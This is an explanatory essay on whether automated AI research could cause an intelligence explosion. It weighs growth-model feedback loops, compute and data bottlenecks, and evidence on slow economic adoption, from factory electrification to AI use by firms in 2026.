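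A 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek shows in general form that two feedback loops can also sustain acceleration together when neither could alone. Suppose that 1% better software makes software improve 0.8% faster and chips 0.3% faster, while 1% better chips make chips improve 0.8% faster and software 0.3% faster. Each loop fades on its own because 0.8 is less than 1. But if both are 1% better, each improves 1.1% faster, which is enough for acceleration.

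The percentages are rough judgements, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. The estimates of the room for growth are no more exact. For software, Davidson and colleagues assume that the first AI as good as a top human expert will take 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in learning, and they guess that software could improve another ten-million-fold beyond the efficiency of the brain. Together, these gains would amount to a trillion-fold increase in effective compute, which would take 12 years at the recent rate of about tenfold a year.

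They describe scenarios in which these explosions follow one another at different speeds. If software alone is too weak to cause an explosion, progress would start at about its 2020–2024 pace and become extremely fast only after years of building factories. If a software explosion stopped after a thousand-fold gain, progress would surge, then pause while the chip industry caught up. If it continued to a million-fold or more, AI might improve technology enough to shorten the delays in chipmaking, so the later explosions would begin at high speed. If the first burst soon faded, outside observers could mistake it for the whole process.

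The route also affects who would hold power. A software explosion would favour whoever already owned the most AI chips and the best algorithms, probably a company in the United States. An AI-technology explosion would also depend on chipmakers and their suppliers in places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and construction on a huge scale, so countries with a large industrial base, such as China, would play a bigger role.

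### The time each round takes

In the basic model, every discovery immediately makes all the AI researchers more productive. Ord argues that this assumption and the choice of formula make a finite-time singularity look easier to reach than it is.

Because the formula raises A to a fixed power, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Under other formulas, growth can speed up forever while A stays finite at every date. This happens, for example, if the number of AI researchers grows with A and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the group's size, so that new efficiency per year is proportional to A × log(A). Ord concedes that this case lies in a narrow range, which stronger diminishing returns would easily rule out.

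Ord argues that improvement comes in rounds, and he proves that a singularity then requires the lengths of all the rounds to add up to a finite time and the gains to add up without limit. Even very large gains cannot make up for rounds that don't shorten fast enough. If the rounds last 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if A is multiplied by an astronomical number each time. If they last 1 month, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, adding the same small amount to A in every round is enough to produce a singularity.

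A delay in using new discoveries greatly slows growth even before efficiency becomes infinite in the basic model. With β at 0.2, efficiency in that model reaches about 11,000 times its starting level after 30 months and becomes infinite after 32. If the AI researchers instead benefit from their discoveries only once every three months, when the company finishes a new model, efficiency after 30 months is only about 290 times its starting level. It passes 1,000 times in month 33 and 10,000 times in month 36, and keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite. The return to research, r, is the same in both versions, so we can't tell them apart from an estimate of r alone.

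Forethought expects training time to delay a software explosion rather than prevent it. If algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could shorten each training run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a more capable model. Some improvements, such as better tools around a model, need no long training. Ord accepts that rounds will become shorter, but expects them to reach a minimum length. He also thinks the fastest loops would soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same. Neither side has measured how short a full round could become. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long their rounds take.

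His objection weakens the case for a singularity much more than the case for dangerously fast progress. He points out that a constant tenfold speed-up of research would bring many of the dangers even if the shape of growth didn't change. The basic model describes growth in A, which measures how cheaply AI can do work it can already do, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent. But even unlimited cheap labour might not produce skill at tasks whose answers are hard to check.

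### Narrow ability and growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that AI does all the research. In their model, better algorithms raise AI's abilities, and those abilities add to the work of human researchers. Acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to efficiency) > 1

Progress depends on the product of the return to research, r, and two elasticities. If r is 2 but each elasticity is 0.5, the product is 0.5 and progress slows.

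The condition concerns the narrow abilities used in AI research. Broader abilities accelerate only if they keep benefiting from better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency grew twice as fast but each gain added only a third as much broad ability as before, broad progress would slow by a third. Progress in AI research could therefore explode while progress in AI's other abilities slows, perhaps because other work requires data that better algorithms do not supply.

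Even within AI research, the condition can hold for a while and then fail. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computation, and that AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Overall efficiency rises quickly at first but never quite doubles, because the other process still needs as much computation as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect spurts mainly in work where a computer can easily check the result, such as making existing code run faster, rather than in the design of new kinds of model.

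METR found a similar pattern when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human programmers compete. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of computing in each run, while returns to spending on human labour diminished much more slowly. This suggests that, at present, giving the same agents more computing time adds little once they have found the easy improvements. But the experiment covered only one task, and a better model might find improvements that these agents missed.

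### A first calibration, and how far to trust it

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to calculate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and chose values for two of the three terms:

- They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both appeared to be tripling every year.
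- From the relation between computing power and ECI scores, they estimated that 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. One point therefore corresponds to roughly 15% more efficiency.

If the return to research is 1, the loop sustains itself only if each efficiency gain raises research effort by at least the same percentage. One more ECI point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

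To estimate the actual gain, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop was a little under 60% as strong as it needed to be.

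Both numbers could be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, and the required gain depends heavily on which one is right. The table varies this growth rate and keeps their other assumptions.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
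| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would already be enough. But the 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because their work is only one input to research, alongside experiments on scarce chips. In a wider METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be 2% to 4% per point, below every threshold in the table. On balance, these figures suggest that the loop was too weak over the period as a whole.

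These figures are less informative about the latest models, because an average over 16 points hides any change along the way. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth 17%, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. However, the threshold may also have risen. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that went to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and efficiency is not, the return to research has fallen and each ECI point has to contribute more to sustain acceleration.

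Ord's warning about finite data also applies here. A product above 1 this year would be evidence for continued acceleration, but it could fall below 1 after a few more doublings, and a product below 1 could rise as AI takes over more of the work. A series of measurements would therefore be much more useful than a single one. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

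## Whether compute, data or unautomated tasks would stop the acceleration

An AI that thinks of a better training method still has to test it, which takes computing power, suitable data and someone able to judge the result. The basic model of automated research omits these requirements and treats effort as a single quantity that grows with the number of AI researchers. If any of them stays scarce, more thinking achieves less and less. The shortage could block the acceleration, delay it, or limit how far it goes once it has begun.

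### How far thought can replace experiments

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while the computing power for experiments stays fixed, and the two inputs have equal weight. The constant-elasticity formula from the models of the whole economy then gives these results.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 1,000 times the labour | Research output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
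| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | about 30 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 2 | 266 times | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output is 1 / (0.5/1,000 + 0.5/1) = 2.0 times its old level, and even infinitely many researchers would add almost nothing more. Every elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but it can be very high. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) considers the case in the third row, where unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If ideas did not become harder to find in the meantime, a decade of progress would then take four months, compared with five years under a ceiling of two.

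Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the condition for an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. If the elasticity is above 1, the return to research, r, still has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, research effort grows only half as fast as labour, so r has to exceed 2. If it is below 1, effort eventually stops growing, and progress keeps accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

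### Evidence from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Over this period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily substitute computing power for researchers should respond by buying far more of it per employee, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. Each of their 27 observations covered one company in one year and included estimates of its headcount, wages, chip rental price and the computing power it used for training.

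In their first version, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. At this elasticity, a shortage of compute would not prevent an explosion. The second version counts experiments near the size of the company's largest models, because a result from a tiny model may not hold for a huge one. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computation became cheaper. This version's estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

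The data are too weak to decide between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute in every company and every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio doesn't distort the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but any change over time would. The second version is especially sensitive to such changes, because a constant ratio means that the number of large experiments never changed.

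The first version is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold for an explosion. With equal weights, research output could still rise to a ceiling of roughly 300 times its original level. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Evidence from a longer period suggests that labour and compute substitute easily for each other, at least when compute means raw computing power. A commenter under Davidson's post estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold since AlexNet in 2012, while the equivalent human labour had grown only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were poor substitutes, companies would by now have more chips than their researchers could use and would spend a shrinking share of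 their budgets on them, but neither has happened. Davidson accepted the argument and concluded that the elasticity for raw compute should be above 0.83. He thought the argument was weaker for large experiments, because the number that a company can afford has probably changed little in a decade.

The commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times as slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If this company would make progress about ten times as slowly, it would be surprising if the gains from faster and better researchers stopped exactly at the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson considered this probably the strongest argument against the bottleneck, but not decisive, because the slow company might have more computing power than it could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more.

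### Smaller, better chosen and cheaper experiments

One way AI researchers could get more out of the same chips is to learn from smaller experiments. If experiments a thousandth of the size were enough, a company could run 1,000 times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To sustain acceleration, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

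Additional labour can also replace some experiments, because researchers can design them more carefully and drop the unpromising ones before they use any chips. This is probably the best reason to expect labour to substitute for some compute, since companies now have too few researchers to examine every proposal at length. It works less well when each experiment depends on the result of the last one, because waiting for each result delays progress however many researchers are available.

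Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could speed up as software improves. An early example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries reduced the training time of language models by 1%. Forethought's argument holds if the size of a useful experiment stays fixed, but fails if experiments have to grow with the company's best model, because better algorithms improve that model in the same proportion. A company with ten times the efficiency and the same chips would train a much more capable model, and a test at a tenth of that model's size would still take a tenth of the computing power used to train it.

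Experiment compute is therefore more likely to cap the acceleration than to prevent it from starting, and nobody knows how high the cap is. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Their central estimates of r are 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, according to a table in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The range for vision extends down to 0.73, well below the threshold. A direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, but that a company could reduce the cost by using AI labour instead of human labour.

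### Algorithmic gains that depend on growing scale

Slower growth in computing power could also make new algorithms less valuable. An earlier study estimated that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed features from a small modern model to find out which inventions were responsible. They measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most features made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to a new network design, made training only about eight times as efficient at this scale.

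The gains were larger for larger models. The transformer, the new design that underlies today's language models, needed about an eighth of its predecessor's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which become more valuable with scale.

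Some of the apparent progress from new ideas therefore comes from a few old ideas becoming more valuable as companies buy more chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency may have risen only about 20-fold in those eleven years, or roughly 30% a year, for a small, fixed computing budget. Efficiency roughly doubled every year for developers whose budgets grew with the industry.

If a shortage of electricity, chips or money slowed the growth of compute, algorithmic progress would slow too. This supports Forethought's decision to lower its estimate of r for a world with a fixed stock of chips. But the effect is smaller than the comparison with a 20-fold gain suggests, because a fixed stock can still be very large. A company that stopped buying chips today would lose only the further gains that come from adding compute. It would keep the full benefit of the transformer at its present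 scale, and would benefit immediately from any new design that worked well at that scale.

The company would still have to find the new design. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at scale take the most computing power to discover and confirm. Gundlach and colleagues add that an invention might even make small models worse and large ones better. Both points weaken the argument for smaller experiments, since a researcher limited to them might discard the most valuable ideas.

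It is uncertain how far this applies to current systems. The largest transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling tests had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the models tested. The study also covers only the period before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress. Its evidence suggests that a halt in compute growth would delay an intelligence explosion until researchers found a new design, and could prevent one if they could not recognise such a design with the chips they had.

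### Skills that are hard to practise

More chips do not help a model learn a skill for which it has no examples and no way to practise. In mathematics and programming, AI can write problems, attempt them and keep the solutions that pass a check as training data for the next model. Testing a program takes seconds. This method fails where checking an answer takes an expert's time, or where the result arrives years later. For example, whether a research programme deserved five years of work may be unclear until the end.

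AI research includes many skills of the second kind. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the publication Transformer, quotes the former GovAI researcher Tom Reed on the experience people need to design experiments, coordinate dozens of projects and run enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, Reed says, developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt to train on them would fail, and learning how to do it would take more time. He expects delays like these to lengthen the takeoff by several years.

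The supply of experts is limited too. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, told the publication that there are only so many top specialists to hire to test a model's resistance to malicious instructions. Cunningham and colleagues are more hopeful about data from training environments than about the internet text that models learn from first. Better filtering of that text seems to give a one-time gain, but AI could help design new environments indefinitely.

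Davidson replies that people learn from far less data than AI does. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, so a much more efficient learning method must be possible. Automated researchers might discover one, develop it on digital tasks and then need only a little data from the physical world. In the discussion of his post, he argued that many copies of an AI learning in parallel could gather more experience in a year than a human expert does in a lifetime. Another participant answered that a sense of which ideas are promising goes out of date as a field advances, and that only contact with the newest experiments can renew it. If so, a lack of compute would contribute to the shortage of data, because those experiments need compute.

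Davidson's reply also depends on automated researchers discovering a new way of learning before they can benefit from it, and Reed thinks this is the kind of discovery they would be worst at making. The two disagree about how long it would take to produce the missing data, but neither claims that it can never be produced, so the data limit is mainly a source of delay. If improving AI at all requires the skills this data would teach, the delay comes before the explosion. Otherwise, AI research could accelerate first, and the rest of AI's abilities would follow later.

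### Tasks that remain with people

People will do the research tasks that AI hasn't yet learned to do. The 100-fold limit for an economy that automates 90% of its tasks, at an elasticity of 0.5, applies equally to research. If people do only 1% of the tasks, the limit is 10,000-fold. The limit therefore rises as AI takes over more tasks, and Tadepalli shows that acceleration can sustain itself even if AI never takes over the last task.

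His model requires two things to improve fast enough: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and how much of that work each chip can do. If only the second improves, the tasks left to humans hold back the whole process. If only the first improves, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Research has a separate return for each kind of improvement, and both returns must exceed 1.

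Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate the share of tasks that AI can do. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. A human share of 10% would fall to 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold. The return for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Better knowledge of how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than better knowledge of all his other inputs combined.

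These figures probably make the human tasks look easier to automate than they are. Tadepalli ranks tasks only by how long they take a skilled person, and METR's tasks are mostly programming. A good researcher may need ten minutes to see that a project isn't worth doing, while an AI that can program for a day without help may still get this wrong. His model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so the 49% applies only if there is enough compute to run them.

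In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that this kind of judgement is central to AI research. Researchers look through data, form intuitions and sometimes commit to a large training run on a hunch. In Tülu 3, a project he worked on, a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics. He calls this a lucky find, since no score would have led an automated search towards it. He also thought that language models were not much better than people at choosing the better of two responses. Models' judgement may now be improving relative to people's. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. They also cite work in which agents doing more open-ended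 research showed weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

Lambert also expects a "complexity brake", a term he takes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. A modern AI product combines a model with search, memory and tools for running code, and Lambert expects each added layer to bring smaller gains. This argument offers a mechanism for β in the growth model but no new estimate of it. He also doubted that companies short of chips would give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of computing power, because they use most of what they have on known ways of improving the next model. Since then, the share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to AI coding has grown rapidly, which counts against this, though coding agents are not free to choose their own experiments.

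By 2026 Lambert accepted that models would become central to their own development. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) argues that friction would still weaken the loop, because adding agents and computing power to the same problem creates more waste and repetition. In the growth model this is a low λ, and if λ falls far enough, r drops below 1 and the acceleration stops. Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. Whether that would be slow depends on how progress is measured, since a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute.

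## The case for a gradual transition through slow adoption

New technologies face far more friction outside AI companies than Lambert expects inside them. Hospitals, factories and offices have to rearrange their work around a new machine before they gain much from it. If AI takes decades to spread from its makers into ordinary use, the economy could change gradually even while AI research speeds up.

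### Electric motors in factories built for steam

The usual example of slow adoption is the electrification of American factories. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used it to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a factory probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began to sell electric power.

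In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the work. Belts between floors ran through holes in the ceiling that could let fire spread. The whole network turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in the room.

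Most manufacturers began by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts like those that steam had turned. Later, many factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The largest gains came when every machine had its own motor, which became common in new plants in the 1920s. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work. Buildings could have a single storey and lighter walls, since they no longer had to support heavy shafts, and engineers could change one department without stopping the others. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* points out that a factory could not get these results just by replacing its engine.

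The table compares the spread of motors with manufacturing productivity, using figures from David, Devine, and David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
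| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power rose from almost nothing to half, yet output per hour grew by only 1.2% a year. Over the next decade it grew by 5.6% a year. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, so the cause was probably something the industries had in common.

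Manufacturers waited so long mainly because their old plants still worked and replacing them would not have been profitable. Electricity also became much cheaper only after about 1914, when utilities built large power stations and connected them over wide areas. Changes in the labor market also contributed. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective and kept their workers for longer, which suited the new factories.

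Electrification therefore shows that a powerful technology can take four decades to change an economy, but AI may not take as long. Much of the delay came from buildings that lasted for decades and from a power grid that did not yet exist, while AI reaches most offices over an internet connection they already have.

### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a day, and the firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%. Those ten workers are producing valuable assets, such as new procedures, training and organised data, but statisticians mostly don't count these as investment, as they would a new building. After the redesign, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity then rises by a third,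 which overstates the improvement because part of it is the return on the earlier, uncounted investment.

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) named this pattern after the shape of its graph. They estimated how much unmeasured investment accompanied software, computer hardware and research in the United States. With that investment included, productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017. The effect of AI was then still small but growing.

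Between 2004 and 2017 the gap widened by about 0.3% a year, an error large enough to matter to economists but too small to hide an intelligence explosion. The J-curve also makes flat productivity hard to interpret, because productivity would look flat if firms were investing heavily in reorganisation, but also if AI were of little use to them. To distinguish these cases, economists would need to measure the investment directly, for example by counting the hours staff spend redesigning their work.

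### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu circulated an estimate of AI's effect over ten years, later published as Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the gain in productivity equals the share of the economy's tasks that a technology affects, multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks. The calculation has four steps:

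1. AI can affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy.
2. Firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. In experiments, AI reduced the labour cost of a task by about 27%. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the total falls by about 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

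He thought even this might be too high because the experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks, so he lowered the figure to 0.53% to allow for harder ones.

The weakest assumption is that AI's abilities and costs will stay close to their levels when researchers collected the inputs. The 20% comes from 2023 ratings of what language models could help with. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, software that recognises things in images, and there is little reason to expect the same figure for agents that write programs or handle correspondence. METR's time horizon has since risen from a few minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours. The next table shows how the result changes with more generous inputs.

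| Tasks AI can affect | Share of those that firms automate | Cost saving | Productivity gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

One input, the share of the economy exposed to AI, also depends on how exposure is defined. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework with more recent studies, and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

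*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. His formula counts cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, but has no term for discoveries that AI makes or for AI that improves AI. Even the last row of the table therefore adds only about 2.3% a year to productivity, roughly enough to double American growth. This is a reasonable estimate of what the AI of 2023 would do if it hardly improved. But people who expect growth of 30% a year rely on the feedback loops in other growth models, and Acemoglu's estimate is no evidence against those loops because it omits them.

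### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the broadest case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they think its effects will depend on people and institutions, as the effects of earlier technologies did. They expect these effects to be large, comparing AI to electricity, but to take decades.

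Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to a changed economy into four stages, each with its own speed limit. First, researchers invent a method or train a more capable model. Companies then turn it into a product, which can take years where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars, for example, took decades because unusual situations kept arising on real roads. Next, people have to learn what the product is good for. Finally, organisations change their structure, and sometimes legislators have to change the law. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this last stage to be the least predictable, because many people have to agree to act together. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century although everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

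People can have a tool and still make little use of it. In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan cites figures showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time when people used it. In medicine, Prospect magazine also describes AI tools for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that often failed in real hospitals. It reports that the Mayo Clinic hired 55% more radiologists while using over 250 AI models.

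Some of these barriers are easier to remove than the comparison with electricity suggests. The publisher O'Reilly cites 2025 figures showing that fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users, and fewer than 7% of paying users, used its "reasoning" models on a given day, although these models had been available for almost a year. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. Their use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to reason. Narayanan and Kapoor see the release as an example of AI developers shifting their emphasis from models to products. It also shows that an AI company, unlike a maker of electric motors, can remove a barrier for hundreds of millions of people with one update.

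Narayanan and Kapoor do not think recursive self-improvement would change their conclusion, because an AI's ability to improve its own design does not by itself make hospitals trust it or parliaments pass laws. Narayanan adds that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If so, slow adoption would also slow AI progress, because developers would have too little data from AI doing real work to train on. This is a version of the data bottleneck, and its severity depends on how much of that work developers can simulate in training environments.

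Society may have little time to deal with dangerous uses of AI even if its economic effects are slow. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that someone who wants to attack a computer network does not have to wait for an organisation to redesign its work, and their case on misuse rests instead on society's ability to build defences. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the economic effects but not of the risks. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, found average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising wages and employment even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable, yet considered the risks abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens agrees that organisations adopt AI slowly where safety is critical, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate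 its impact.

### Most of the value may come from ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that AI will automate research before the rest of the economy. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary jobs across the economy.

One of their reasons is that research accounts for less of economic growth than people assume, because much of growth comes from adding workers and equipment. In Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about a quarter, while doubling all labour and capital doubles output straight away. The other reason is that a researcher's job requires many abilities, including doing practical work and managing long projects. By the time AI can do the whole job, it should be able to do most other jobs too, and would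 already be changing the economy.

The second reason applies better to biology or engineering than to AI research, which is done almost entirely on computers and depends heavily on programming, where AI is strongest. Under Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad abilities, AI research could speed up while AI remains poor at most other work. Erdil has judged explosive growth about as likely as not once AI can do nearly all tasks. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks wide deployment matters most, but he expects it to have a far larger effect than they do.

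### Adoption, output, jobs and revenue in 2026

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *AI and Employment*, both discussed these figures in August 2026. At that rate, the share would reach 50% in a little under five years. Electric motors took about two decades to go from under 5% of factory power to half of it. But a firm counts as an AI user even if it uses AI for only a few minutes a week, while the share of factory power measures how much of the work electric motors did.

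Large companies are adopting AI agents faster, with little effect on their profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were extending agents across their business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. This is roughly the pattern expected from the J-curve while firms are paying to reorganise. Alternatively, many of the agents may not save much. A survey of managers is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

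Software should be the easiest case for AI, because programmers adopted it early and their product is digital. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. The 180% and 30% figures may not apply to the same projects. People still had to decide what to build, review the code and find users, and these tasks limited releases and downloads, as the growth models predict. The study also suggests that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of progress in AI research.

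The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs comes from young workers. In 2025 the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment had fallen among the youngest workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Their update of August 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs 19% below that of their peers. Critics of the original study pointed out that interest rates rose sharply from 2022 and that technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. The original study compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of shocks to the whole firm but not of shocks to junior programmers in particular.

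If AI did cause the gap, it did so without any large reorganisation. A firm can stop hiring beginners long before it redesigns everyone else's work. Productivity can therefore grow slowly while beginners go through a fast and painful change.

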